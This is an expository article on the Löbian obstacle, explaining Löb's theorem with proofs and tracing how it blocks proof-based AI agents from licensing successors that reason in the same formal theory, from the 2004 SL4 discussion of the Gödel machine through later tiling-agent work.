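# The Löbian obstacle to self-trust in proof-based agents

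## Agents that act on proofs, and what Löb's theorem says

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in mathematical logic and the theory of artificial agents. It concerns a program that takes an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action serves its goal. The problem arises when the action is to build another program of the same kind or to rewrite the program's own code. To approve the new program by general reasoning, the old one would have to prove that whatever the new one proves is true. If both use the same axioms, a theorem from Martin Löb's *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) rules this out, because it implies that no consistent theory containing basic arithmetic can prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

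### An agent that waits for a proof

A proof-based agent, in outline, is a program that takes an action only after proving a statement about that action. The exact statement it has to prove is its criterion of action. For example, a program that controls the valve on a boiler might have a theory T, a description of the boiler in T's language, and a list of possible actions. For each action, it searches for a proof in T of a sentence such as "if the program takes this action, the pressure stays below the limit". If it finds a proof, it takes the action. Otherwise it leaves the valve alone.

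Proofs are attractive because they cover cases nobody has tested. An engineer can run a sorting routine on a million lists and still miss the one on which it fails, whereas a proof that the routine sorts every list rules out such a failure. Small risks also accumulate when a machine rewrites itself repeatedly. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging the machine's goal, the probability that the goal is still intact after a thousand rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A proof reduces the risk at each step to that of a hardware fault or a bug in the proof checker, provided that the axioms are true and the description of the machine is accurate.

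That proviso is a large one. Kumar (2017), in slides on formal methods for AI, called proofs about AI systems premature because nobody could yet specify precisely what such systems should do. He still saw a reason to study logic. An AI system may have to rely on more powerful agents, including its own successors, and it can reason about them only abstractly, in a way that formal logic models. In *Vingean Reflection* (MIRI, 2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares likewise wanted an agent's reasoning about its own future versions to be reliable. The boiler program is therefore a simplified object of study, chosen because one can prove things about it. Patrick LaVictoire, whose introduction to Löb's theorem MIRI released the same year, similarly explained the institute's interest in this 1950s result by saying that it shows, in its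 simplest form, the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about.

### How arithmetic can describe proofs

A formal theory is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further sentences from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires a mechanical method for deciding whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step obeys the rules. A computer can therefore check any alleged proof line by line.

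The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number after", addition and multiplication. Its axioms are a few elementary facts about these, plus the principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction supplies infinitely many axioms, one for each property the language can express, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine. Below, T is PA or any theory that includes it.

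A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory is useless to the boiler program because, in ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, including both "opening the valve is safe" and "opening the valve is unsafe".

PA is a theory of numbers, so it can express statements about proofs, which are strings of symbols, only if those strings are coded as numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how to do this in 1931. The method, sketched in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, is to assign a number to each basic symbol and then combine each sequence of numbers into a single number. One way to combine them is to use them as exponents of successive primes. If the symbol "0" has the number 1 and the symbol "=" has the number 2, the formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, and its code is 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90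 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so the same method can code a whole proof as one very large number. Other schemes work equally well, as long as a machine can convert strings to numbers and back.

Under such a coding, "this is a proof of φ" becomes a relation between two numbers, and a machine can check whether it holds. PA has a formula for this relation, Proof(x, φ), where φ stands for its code number. If the number n codes a proof of φ, PA proves Proof(n, φ) by calculation, and otherwise it proves the negation the same way.

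The sentence □φ abbreviates "there is a number x such that Proof(x, φ)", and logicians call the formula behind the box a provability predicate. We write □_T φ when it matters which theory T the proofs belong to. □φ is a sentence of arithmetic, of the same sort as a claim that some equation has a whole-number solution. As with those claims, a search can find and check a proof of φ if one exists, but no amount of searching can establish that none exists, and T may be unable to prove that φ is unprovable.

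### Three claims that look alike

With the box in hand, it is easy to run together three different claims about a sentence φ. In symbols, with "T ⊢" for "T proves", they are:

- T ⊢ φ. There is a proof of φ from the axioms of T.
- T ⊢ □φ. There is a proof, from the axioms of T, that a number coding a proof of φ exists.
- T ⊢ □φ → φ. There is a proof, from the axioms of T, that if φ is provable, then φ.

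Let φ be 2 + 2 = 4. All three claims hold. T ⊢ □φ → φ holds trivially, because T proves φ and therefore proves any implication that has φ as its conclusion.

Now let φ be 0 = 1, and suppose T is consistent. Then T does not prove 0 = 1. It also does not prove □(0 = 1), provided that whenever T proves that a number with some checkable property exists, one does exist. The sentence "if 0 = 1 is provable in T, then 0 = 1" is true because 0 = 1 is not provable in T, but T does not prove this sentence either.

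### What the box obeys

Löb's argument needs three facts about provability, which go by the name of derivability conditions. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, give them handy names:

1. Necessitation: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Whatever T proves, T also proves to be provable. Given an actual proof, T can confirm by calculation that its code number has the right property.
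2. Distributivity: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). T proves that if "φ implies ψ" and φ are both provable, then so is ψ. One takes the two proofs, puts them end to end and adds a line.
3. Internal necessitation: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. T proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable.

Necessitation is a rule we apply from outside T once we have a proof of φ, whereas internal necessitation is a theorem of T, proved by carrying out the argument for that rule within T. Neither gives φ → □φ ("if φ is true, then φ is provable"), which is false whenever φ is true and T cannot prove it.

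None of this is deep, but checking it in full detail is laborious. Lawrence Paulson completed a computer-checked proof of Gödel's second theorem in 2015, and Bailitis and colleagues extended it to cover Löb's theorem. They had hoped to find a much shorter route, but concluded that there was none of the kind they wanted. The step from the conditions to the theorem is easy, though, and fits in a dozen lines.

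### Löb's theorem and its proof

Gödel had constructed a sentence that is true exactly when it is unprovable, and had shown that a consistent T cannot prove it. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether T can prove a sentence H for which T proves H ↔ □H, so that H is true exactly when it is provable. At first sight both answers seem possible, since H would be true if provable and false if unprovable.

Löb showed that H is provable. His first version dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and the journal's referee suggested the general statement that now bears his name:

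If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Henkin's question is then a special case, since H ↔ □H implies □H → H. In general, T proves "if S is provable, then S" only if T proves S itself.

The way into the proof is a paradox that Löb printed at the end of the same paper, again at the referee's suggestion. With Santa Claus in it, the paradoxical sentence runs:

"If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists."

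Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds: if it is true, Santa Claus exists. We have supposed that it is true, so Santa Claus exists. So far, this shows only that *if* the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That conditional is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists.

This is Curry's paradox, named after Haskell Curry, who published a version in 1942. Graham Priest compares it with Löb's theorem in *Inference* (2021) and describes the standard diagnosis. The argument assumes that "A is true" is equivalent to A for every sentence A, and this principle cannot hold without restriction. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". The same principle cannot be assumed for provability, so each step that relied on it needs a new justification, and the three derivability conditions supply most of them.

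First comes the sentence itself. It has to be a sentence of arithmetic, which has no word for "this sentence". Löb got around that with a substitution. Number the formulas that contain a variable a, and let s(a) be the code of the sentence that results from taking formula number a and writing the numeral for a in place of its variable. Now consider the formula "if the sentence with code s(a) is provable, then φ". It has a code number too; call it k. Write k in place of the variable:

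"If the sentence with code s(k) is provable, then φ."

By definition, s(k) is the code of the sentence obtained by substituting k for the variable in formula number k. That is the sentence just displayed, which we call L. T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). The diagonal lemma generalizes this construction to any property expressible in arithmetic. People often say that L "says of itself" that its provability would imply φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on that phrase, since the lemma shows only that two sentences are provably equivalent, not that they mean the same thing. The proof uses only the equivalence.

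Assume, then, that T ⊢ □φ → φ. The goal is T ⊢ φ.

| Line | T proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → φ) | one half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | necessitation, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → φ) | distributivity, from line 3 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | distributivity again, from line 4 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | internal necessitation |
| 7 | □L → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
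| 8 | □L → φ | line 7 and the assumption □φ → φ |
| 9 | L | line 8 and the other half of line 1 |
| 10 | □L | necessitation, from line 9 |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

Supposing L provable gives only the provability of φ (line 7), whereas supposing the Santa Claus sentence true gave Santa Claus's existence directly. The steps up to line 7 are harmless and hold for any φ, even 0 = 1. We use the assumption only at line 8, to get from "φ is provable" to φ. The argument then ends as the paradox does. Line 8 is the right-hand side of L, so T proves L. L is therefore provable, and φ follows.

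The same reasoning works inside T, so T itself proves a version of the theorem: □(□φ → φ) → □φ. According to nLab's *Löb's theorem*, to show that a statement is provable, it is enough to prove it under the assumption that it is provable. This method does not make falsehoods provable, because a consistent T proves □φ → φ only for a φ that it can prove anyway.

Changing the logic might avoid the conclusion, and Priest thinks this option deserves more attention than it gets. If T's axioms are sound, every sentence of the form □φ → φ is true, and a theory of arithmetic ought to capture the truths of arithmetic, including these. Some theories do prove all of them. They use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Löb's proof fails there because modus ponens (the rule that takes one from A and "if A then B" to B) is not valid. Such a theory also proves both Gödel's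 sentence and its negation. That may be acceptable to a philosopher of mathematics, but the logic looks like a poor choice for the boiler program. The program would need a further rule for when it proves an action both safe and unsafe, and it could no longer count on inferring "the pressure stays low" from "if the valve opens, the pressure stays low" and "the valve opens".

### Gödel's second theorem and the soundness schema

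The consistency of T can be stated by taking φ to be a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1, which logicians write as ⊥. "T is consistent" then becomes ¬□⊥, which means that T has no proof of ⊥. Denying a sentence is logically equivalent to saying that it implies a contradiction, so ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. In the example from LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 were provable, then 2 + 2 = 5".

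Suppose now that T proves its own consistency, that is, T ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥. Then Löb's theorem gives T ⊢ ⊥, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved this before Löb's theorem was known, using his unprovable sentence. The result concerns only what follows from T's axioms, and it leaves open whether T's consistency can be established by other means, such as a proof in a stronger theory.

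The consistency of T is one case of its soundness schema, the collection of all sentences □φ → φ, one for every sentence φ in the language. Together these sentences express that whatever T proves is true. Consistency alone guarantees this for some kinds of φ, but in general the schema is stronger. By Löb's theorem, T can prove exactly those instances in which it already proves φ, and there the conditional adds nothing. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* notes that for PA, the unprovable instances include every one in which φ is false, even though those instances are true on the ordinary understanding of the numbers. They also include the instances in which φ is true but T cannot prove it.

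This is awkward for an agent because T comes so close to proving the schema. For any sentence φ and any particular number n, T ⊢ Proof(n, φ) → φ. If n codes a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and the implication follows. If n does not, T proves by calculation that it does not, and the implication again follows. But □φ → φ is equivalent to the generalisation that for *every* number x, if x codes a proof of φ then φ, and T does not prove that single sentence unless it proves φ.

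The boiler program can check a finished proof that some new control routine keeps the pressure down, repeat the steps and reach the conclusion itself. But when it reasons about proofs that nobody has found yet, T offers no general way to derive φ from the assumption that one of them will end in φ.

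## Why an agent cannot license a successor that uses its own theory

When a program decides whether to build another program that will search for proofs, it has to reason about proofs that nobody has found yet. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this decision in a small formal model with two agents, a parent A1 and a successor A0. The numbering runs backwards so that the last agent in a chain is always A0. A1 licenses A0, or approves building it, by proving that doing so meets A1's criterion of action. If both agents use the same theory, one step of that proof fails.

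### Two agents and two registers

For example, suppose a world has two registers, memory cells that each hold a number. Both start at 0. The goal G is for the two numbers to add up to 8 and multiply to 12, which 2 and 6 do in either order. Reaching G is worth $20, leaving both registers at 0 is worth $0, and any other result costs $1,000.

A0 can write one pair of numbers into the registers. We use b for an action of this kind, such as "write 2 and 6". Inside a formula, b is short for the sentence "A0 does b". A0 reasons in a theory T₀ that contains arithmetic and a description of the registers, and its criterion of action is:

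A0 does b only after finding a proof in T₀ of b → G.

For "write 2 and 6", such a proof takes a few lines of arithmetic. The action to worry about is "write 3 and 5", which gives the right sum but a product of 15, so A0 would lose $1,000.

A0 may also search forever without finding a proof. It then writes nothing and the registers stay at 0. We call this the default outcome, D. It has to be harmless, because a parent usually cannot tell in advance whether its successor's search will succeed. The boiler program would be in a worse position here. If pressure is building up, leaving the valve alone may be the most dangerous thing to do, and a parent would have to prove that its successor finds a safe action in time. The register world leaves this complication out. A1 needs a guarantee only about what A0 does if it acts:

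A1 builds A0 only after finding a proof in T₁ that if it builds A0, then G or D.

The two rules differ slightly because A0 requires G, while A1 also accepts D. In a longer chain, both rules would use "G or D", and the argument below would work the same way.

A1 builds A0 only if it finds a proof, however unlikely a bad write may be. An agent that weighed the odds would build A0 whenever the chance of a bad write was below about 2%, the point at which the small chance of losing $1,000 cancels the large chance of gaining $20.

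A1 could work out 2 and 6 for itself in a world this small. Delegation makes sense if the equations are so hard that A1 would need years to solve them, while A0, on better hardware, would need an afternoon. A1 then has to approve A0 before anyone knows which numbers A0 will write. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this requirement the Vingean principle.

### The parent's reasoning

A1 has A0's source code, which contains a search routine, a proof checker and a single instruction that writes to the registers. A1 can establish by reading the code, without running the search, that this instruction runs only after the checker has accepted a proof of b → G for the action in question. It can then try to reason as follows, where b is any action available to A0 and every line assumes that A1 builds A0.

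| Step | What A1 needs to prove in T₁ | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b → □_T₀(b → G) | A0's code: it does b only after finding a proof |
| 2 | □_T₀(b → G) → (b → G) | soundness schema for T₀ |
| 3 | b → (b → G) | steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | b → G | step 3, which assumes b twice |
| 5 | if A0 never acts, then D | the registers start at 0 and only A0 writes to them |
| 6 | G or D | steps 4 and 5, since A0 either acts or does not |

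Step 1 is ordinary program verification, and steps 3 to 6 need little more than propositional logic. The difficulty is in step 2, where A1 infers "b leads to G" from "T₀ proves that b leads to G". This inference uses the instance of the soundness schema in which φ is b → G. A1 needs an instance for every action that A0 might take, because it does not know which one A0 will choose.

A parent seems to have no argument for such a successor except that it acts only on proofs and that what it proves is true. A person who switches on a proof-based agent relies on the same argument. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) make this comparison in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, where they want an agent to be able to justify a successor of its own design by the argument that its designers used to justify the agent.

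### A parent with a stronger theory

The reasoning succeeds if A1's theory is strong enough. Suppose A0 uses PA and A1 uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. In ZFC, A1 can define the set of natural numbers and what it means for a sentence of arithmetic to be true of that set. A1 can then prove that PA's axioms are true of it and that each rule of inference preserves truth. It follows by induction on the length of the proof that every theorem of PA is true. ZFC therefore proves □_PA φ → φ for every sentence φ of arithmetic, including the false ones.

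When the registers and A0's program are coded as numbers, b → G is a sentence of arithmetic. Step 2 is valid for every b, and A1 builds A0 without first looking for the right numbers.

"Write 3 and 5" causes no trouble either. A1 has "if A0 writes 3 and 5, then G" from step 4 and "if A0 writes 3 and 5, then not G" from arithmetic. It concludes that A0 will never write 3 and 5, and so learns something about A0's future behaviour from a general fact about PA and a reading of the code.

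The drawback is that the successor has a weaker theory than its parent. If A0 wants to build a successor of its own, that successor needs a theory weaker than PA, and each later successor needs a weaker theory still.

### The same theory on both sides

Now let both agents use the same theory T. Step 2 becomes

□_T(b → G) → (b → G),

and A1 has to prove it in T. By Löb's theorem, T proves this sentence only if T proves b → G outright.

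For "write 2 and 6" it does, by the few lines of arithmetic mentioned above. But A1 needs step 2 for all of A0's possible actions, and one of them is "write 3 and 5". To license A0 by this route, A1 would have to prove in T:

If A0 writes 3 and 5, then the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12.

In the lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, Grigoryan (2026) summarizes the problem by noting that the parent can prove "if 'this action is safe' is provable, then it is safe" only by proving that the action is safe, which is the job it wanted to hand over. Grigoryan concludes that the parent would essentially have to reprove everything itself. This is right for good actions, where the only harm is wasted effort, but it understates the difficulty for bad ones. A1's general argument requires a proof about 3 and 5, and A0 will never have one for A1 to redo.

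The designers cannot solve this by adding step 2 to the axioms, because the resulting theory would be inconsistent. They can write down a theory whose axioms include its own soundness schema, and the diagonal lemma makes this circular definition legitimate, as Fallenstein and Soares point out. But the theory then contains □φ → φ for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it proves every φ. A1 would license any successor, and A0 would write the first pair of numbers for which it found a proof.

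Adding the soundness schema for the *old* theory T is harmless if T is sound. It gives A1 a stronger theory than A0's, just as set theory is stronger than PA.

### A conditional that is true because nothing happens

Löb's theorem requires T to prove the sentence "If A0 writes 3 and 5, then G". We have every reason to expect this sentence to be true, even though 3 times 5 is not 12. In classical logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, and A0 should never write 3 and 5, because it acts only on proofs and we are supposing that T is sound. So T might be able to prove the sentence.

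If T is sound, it cannot prove "if A0 writes 3 and 5, then G", because A0 is looking for a proof of this very sentence. Suppose T did prove it. A0 would eventually find the proof and, unless it had already acted on another, write 3 and 5. The registers would then hold 3 and 5 and G would fail, so T would have proved a false sentence.

This conclusion requires only that T is consistent. If A0 writes 3 and 5, its run up to that point is a finite computation, so T can prove, step by step, that A0 writes them. From this and the conditional, T proves G. But T also proves the negation of G by arithmetic, so T is inconsistent.

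So the sentence is true, but only as long as T does not prove it, much like Gödel's unprovable sentence. If we assume that T is sound, we can see from outside T that A0 is safe, because it will write 2 and 6, or 6 and 2, or nothing. T cannot prove that A0 is safe, because A0 would treat the proof as permission to write 3 and 5.

This argument starts from what A0 would do with a proof and does not use Löb's theorem. The failure of step 2 rules out only the way of licensing A0 set out in the table, but this argument applies to other ways too. Any general proof that A0's actions all lead to G must cover "write 3 and 5", so it contains a proof of the forbidden conditional, however A1 arrived at it.

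The qualification about A0 having "already acted" matters. If A0 reaches the proof about 2 and 6 first, it writes those numbers and stops. T can also prove each step of that run, and so proves that A0 never writes 3 and 5. The conditional about 3 and 5 is then a theorem, but it is harmless because A0 has stopped and cannot act on it. A1 could license this A0, but only by working out beforehand what A0 will do, which is the work A1 was meant to avoid.

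### What the parent cannot rule out

Although it is plain to us that A0 will not write 3 and 5, A1 cannot prove it, because A1 cannot prove that T is consistent. An inconsistent T would prove every sentence, including "if A0 writes 3 and 5, then G", and an A0 that checked this action first would find the proof and write 3 and 5. A proof in T that A0 refrains would therefore amount to a proof in T that T is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

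*A simple model of the Löbstacle*, whose title uses a nickname for the obstacle, has a worked case in which this costs an agent money, or at any rate points. Imagine a line of agents numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, all of them reasoning in PA. Each has three options when its turn comes:

- quit, which brings 0;
- explode, which brings −10;
- continue, which brings 2⁻ⁿ for agent number n, plus whatever the next agent's choice brings.

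If every agent continues, the rewards are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and agent 0's total approaches 2. If a later agent explodes, quitting would have been better. The agents should therefore continue, provided they can trust one another not to explode.

Each agent goes through a list of claims of the form "this action brings at least u", starting with the highest u, and takes the action in the first claim that PA proves. Suppose the next agent's list begins with the claim that exploding brings at least −5. The claim is false, so if PA is consistent, it does not prove the claim and the next agent will not explode. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove the claim, and the next agent would explode at once.

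The present agent cannot rule this out in PA. As far as it can prove, continuing may bring at most 1 now and −10 afterwards, a total of −9 or less, while quitting provably brings 0. If its own list includes a value above −9 and no higher than 0, it therefore quits and forgoes the payments, even though the explosion will never happen.

The agents do continue if their lists come in a suitable order, so the example alone does not show that trust among agents with the same theory always fails. It does show that a remote possibility, the inconsistency of PA, can stop them. Few mathematicians seriously doubt that PA is consistent, and an agent that could assign a probability to its consistency would very likely continue. But these agents act only on proofs, and PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

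### A fallback in place of a goal

The trouble also arises in the model in Fallenstein and Soares, which has neither the register world's all-or-nothing goal nor its conditionals about actions that nobody takes. Their agent consists of a "suggester", which nobody needs to trust, and a verifier. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof, and the verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it carries out a fixed fallback, which might be to do nothing.

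The sentence to prove is also different. It is a comparison of expected utilities, where the expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

The expected utility of this action is at least that of the fallback.

The agent makes an observation and then acts, and its action may install a new policy that will govern its next choice. The model includes a probability for each observation the agent might make next, and some probability for an accident in which the agent's next action no longer follows from its policy.

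Suppose the new policy has the same two parts, with its own suggester, verifier and fallback. The parent must show that installing it is at least as good as the old fallback. Fallenstein and Soares derive this from three assumptions: the action really does install the new policy, installing the new policy and then using its fallback would do at least as well as the old fallback, and the soundness schema holds for the successor's theory. The proof is much like the one in the table above. By inspecting the new verifier, the parent shows that the successor will either use its fallback or take an action it has proved to be at least as good. The soundness schema lets the parent infer that such an action really is at least as good, so in both cases installing the new policy does at least as well as the old fallback.

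Whether the assumptions about the environment hold depends on the case. But if the two theories are the same, the soundness assumption fails however favourable the environment is. For this assumption to hold, T would have to prove, by Löb's theorem, that *every* action is at least as good as the new fallback for every observation, so the fallback would be the worst possible policy.

In this model, the fallback leaves the registers at 0 and earns $0, while writing 3 and 5 loses $1,000. For A0 to write 3 and 5, T would have to prove that −1000 is at least 0. This statement is not conditional on A0 writing 3 and 5, so it cannot be true merely because A0 abstains. It is false, and a theory that contains arithmetic and proves it is inconsistent.

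If the agent and its successor both use ZFC, the agent cannot complete the derivation, so it keeps to its fallback instead of installing the new policy. This holds even for a rewrite that changes neither the theory nor the method of choosing actions. Such a rewrite is about as safe as a change can be, but the agent still has no general argument for it.

### Checking a proof instead of trusting a prover

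None of this prevents A1 from using A0's results once they exist. Weaver's (2013) *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes a machine M that builds an assistant to prove theorems. Both reason in the same system, and M may perform a certain action once it has established a sentence A. The assistant reports that it has proved A. M knows how the assistant works and does not doubt the report, so it knows that a proof of A exists. M still cannot act, because it has established only that A is provable (□A) and needs to establish A itself.

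M can, however, ask for the proof and check it line by line. It has then proved A itself and may go ahead. Weaver remarks that M must do this check even though it knows the result in advance.

Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about proofs in general, but not what it can prove about a particular proof. A1 can therefore license an A0 that never touches the registers and sends each proof to A1 for inspection. This is often useful, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But such an A0 is only an assistant, because A1 has to keep running to inspect every step and can never be replaced by something better.

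Weaver also considers a change to the rule: whenever A entitles the machine to act, let □A entitle it too. This takes care of the assistant's report. It does not enable A1 to license A0, as one can see by following A1's reasoning under the new rule. If A0 acts, T can retrace the run, so T proves that "A0 does b" is provable. By step 1, "b → G" is provable as well, and hence so is G. If A0 does not act, D holds. A1 thus arrives at:

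D holds, or G is provable.

To build A0 under the relaxed rule, A1 needs a proof of "G or D" or a proof that "G or D" is provable. It has neither, and knows only that "G or D" is either true or provable, not which. Weaver lists this pattern, "A or □A", as a separate difficulty, which the relaxed rule does not remove.

Relaxing the rule further can easily make it too permissive. Suppose an action counts as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves it acceptable. Then T proves, directly from the definition, that any provably acceptable action is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, every action is then acceptable, by the same argument that proves Henkin's sentence. The rule would therefore allow A0 to write 3 and 5.

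*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues instead that anyone who relies on conclusions reached in a logic must already believe that the logic is sound, even though the logic cannot prove it. The agent therefore holds this belief outside its theory. On this view, the belief does not depend on who produced a proof, so it extends to other agents' proofs and removes the obstacle.

This seems to explain correctly why people would be willing to switch on A1. They believe that T is sound, and they can approve A1 and A0 by the same reasoning. But A1 acts only on what it has proved in T, so a belief held outside T has no effect on what it builds. The designers could change A1's criterion so that it may also draw conclusions from the belief. If it does so by fixed rules that a computer can check, T and the belief together form a stronger theory. A1 can use that theory to license a successor that reasons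 in T alone. To license a successor that also has the belief, A1 would have to prove that the stronger theory is sound, and Löb's theorem applies to that theory too.

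## How the problem was first stated for self-modifying AI

Yudkowsky raised the difficulty in 2004, before the two-agent model of 2013, in an argument about the Gödel machine. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) had described this design for a self-improving program in *Gödel Machines*.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine does two things at once. It chooses actions by some initial method, which may be a poor one, and meanwhile it works through possible proofs in a formal theory. The theory's axioms describe the machine's hardware, its initial code and its utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score. Suppose the search turns up a proof that some new program p′ satisfies

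expected utility of switching to p′ now > expected utility of keeping the present code for now.

The machine then replaces its code with p′. It may replace any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, and Schmidhuber (2009) described the design as "fully self-referential".

The right-hand side of the inequality is harder to exceed than it looks, because keeping the present code "for now" includes every later rewrite that code might make. Suppose the machine has 1,000 turns left and earns 1 point per turn. If it keeps its present code, its proof search will find a program at turn 100 that earns 10 points per turn, so keeping the code is worth 100 + 9,000 = 9,100 points. A program that earns 2 points per turn but has no proof search is worth only 2,000, so the machine should reject it even though it would double the current rate. If that program also kept the search running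 and still found the better program at turn 100, it would be worth 9,200 points, and the machine should switch.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows from this comparison. If the axioms are true, then whenever the machine rewrites itself, switching at that moment is worth more than waiting for the search to find something else. The machine therefore never takes a small gain that prevents a larger one later. "Optimal" here means only "better than waiting", and there may be far better programs that the search would never find.

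A machine with such a strict rule may never rewrite itself. In *AI reflection problem*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong from about 2011, one commenter argued that the first rewrite would probably look like a jump straight to the best strategy, and asked whether the search would find it. It would in easy cases, such as when pulling a lever gives the maximum reward. The machine can then prove that no program beats one that always pulls the lever, so it pulls the lever forever and never improves its proof search. In harder cases, the best strategy may be uncomputable, or the machine's axioms may be too weak to prove that it is best, and the commenter saw no reason why the search should ever end. Löb's theorem would then be only one of many obstacles. Another commenter pointed out that the machine could not even provisionally justify using RSA, a standard encryption method, without a proof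 that RSA is unbreakable.

The machine's first rewrite need not adopt the best strategy. In the example above, it could switch to the program that earns 2 per turn and keeps searching. But to prove that this switch is an improvement, the machine would have to predict what it will find and act on in both the current proof search and the new one. The obvious way for a program to predict its own actions leads to an infinite regress, as noted in the same discussion. A shortcut would have to use general facts about proofs not yet found, and Löb's theorem prevents the machine from proving those facts.

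### The 2004 exchange

Yudkowsky applied Löb's theorem to the problem in October 2004, in a thread titled *A difficulty with AI reflectivity* on SL4, a mailing list about the long-term future of technology. He was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. He wrote that to switch to a new proof verifier, the Gödel machine would apparently have to prove "that if the proof-verifier accepts P, then P", which is the soundness schema for the verifier. If the new verifier accepts the same proofs as the old one, Löb's theorem prevents the machine from proving the schema in general.

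Michael Roy Ames (2004) asked what problem Yudkowsky was trying to solve, and observed that people do not go "up in flames" over such puzzles because they accept a reasonable level of doubt. He thought a designed system could do the same and check its conclusions against the world. That is a reason to build something other than a Gödel machine, which by definition requires complete proof. Paul Fidika (2004) thought about the problem for two days and tried restating it as a puzzle about random strings of bits.

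Two other replies came closer. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that the machine needs to prove something weaker: if the new verifier accepts P, then either P is true or the old verifier would have accepted P. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued that the point of a new prover is speed. It is therefore enough for the machine to show that both provers have the same theorems:

□_new P ↔ □_old P, for every P.

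Löb's theorem does not rule out either proposal. One can prove that two programs always give the same answers without proving that the answers are right, and if the two provers are identical, the claim that they agree is a tautology. So a machine that compares its new code with its old code avoids part of the difficulty.

Yudkowsky (2004) replied that this falls short of what Schmidhuber's machine requires, which is a proof of higher expected utility. Suppose the machine starts with a program that repeatedly presses a button, and each press delivers the equivalent of an electric shock. A version that runs twice as fast delivers twice as many shocks in the same time. Speed is an improvement only if the existing program does something worthwhile, which for the prover means producing reliable proofs. If the machine cannot prove that its proofs are reliable, its designers have to add this as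 an assumption, and Yudkowsky did not know how to do so without running into Gödel's and Löb's theorems.

He sketched a repair that would split the machine into a verifier and everything else. The machine could replace its verifier if it proved that the new one accepted only proofs the old one would accept. For any other rewrite, it would have to prove that the change raised expected utility, and that proof could assume the verifier was correct. He was not sure this assumption was allowable, and because he had not formalised the argument, he warned that it might contain "some catastrophic flaw". The repair also weakens Schmidhuber's original claim, because the machine would judge different parts of itself by different rules and could never change certain parts, such as the interface between the verifier and everything else.

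Wei Dai thought the split unnecessary. He argued that the designers could choose the axioms so that the only way to prove that a new verifier raises expected utility was to prove that it accepts exactly the same proofs, but faster. He conceded that such a machine would miss any improvement its axioms could not prove, and could not repair a carelessly written utility function. In his reply of 22 October, Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this. He said he had never come across a formal system for expected utility, let alone one that could prove facts about the utility of rewriting a theorem prover. For some shortcuts the proof is straightforward. Alpha-beta search, which game-playing programs use to skip irrelevant moves, provably gives the same result as a full search. But proving that a shortcut is *probably* worth taking, when it sometimes fails, seemed to him a new kind of problem.

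Goertzel also raised the possibility of a paraconsistent or even an inconsistent AI, whose initial axioms would not confine it in the same way. Yudkowsky liked the idea of a system that could encounter a contradiction without then proving everything. But he saw no use in one that believed contradictions, unless someone could show that it tended to prove true and useful things over others.

Even a working repair would not have satisfied Yudkowsky. A machine that accepts a new verifier only if the old one would have accepted the same proofs can become faster, but it can never conclude that its mathematics was too narrow. He wanted an AI that could weigh classical mathematics against intuitionistic mathematics, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. He used the Gödel machine to illustrate this larger difficulty.

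### The 2011 talk and the attempts that followed

Yudkowsky presented the problem to a wider audience in October 2011, in a talk on open problems at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012) reports the talk's first question as how, given Löb's theorem, an AI can hand over to a successor that is better at maximizing expected utility and still "believes in as much mathematics as the original AI". The last condition rules out the easy answer, in which an AI that reasons in set theory approves a successor that reasons only in PA.

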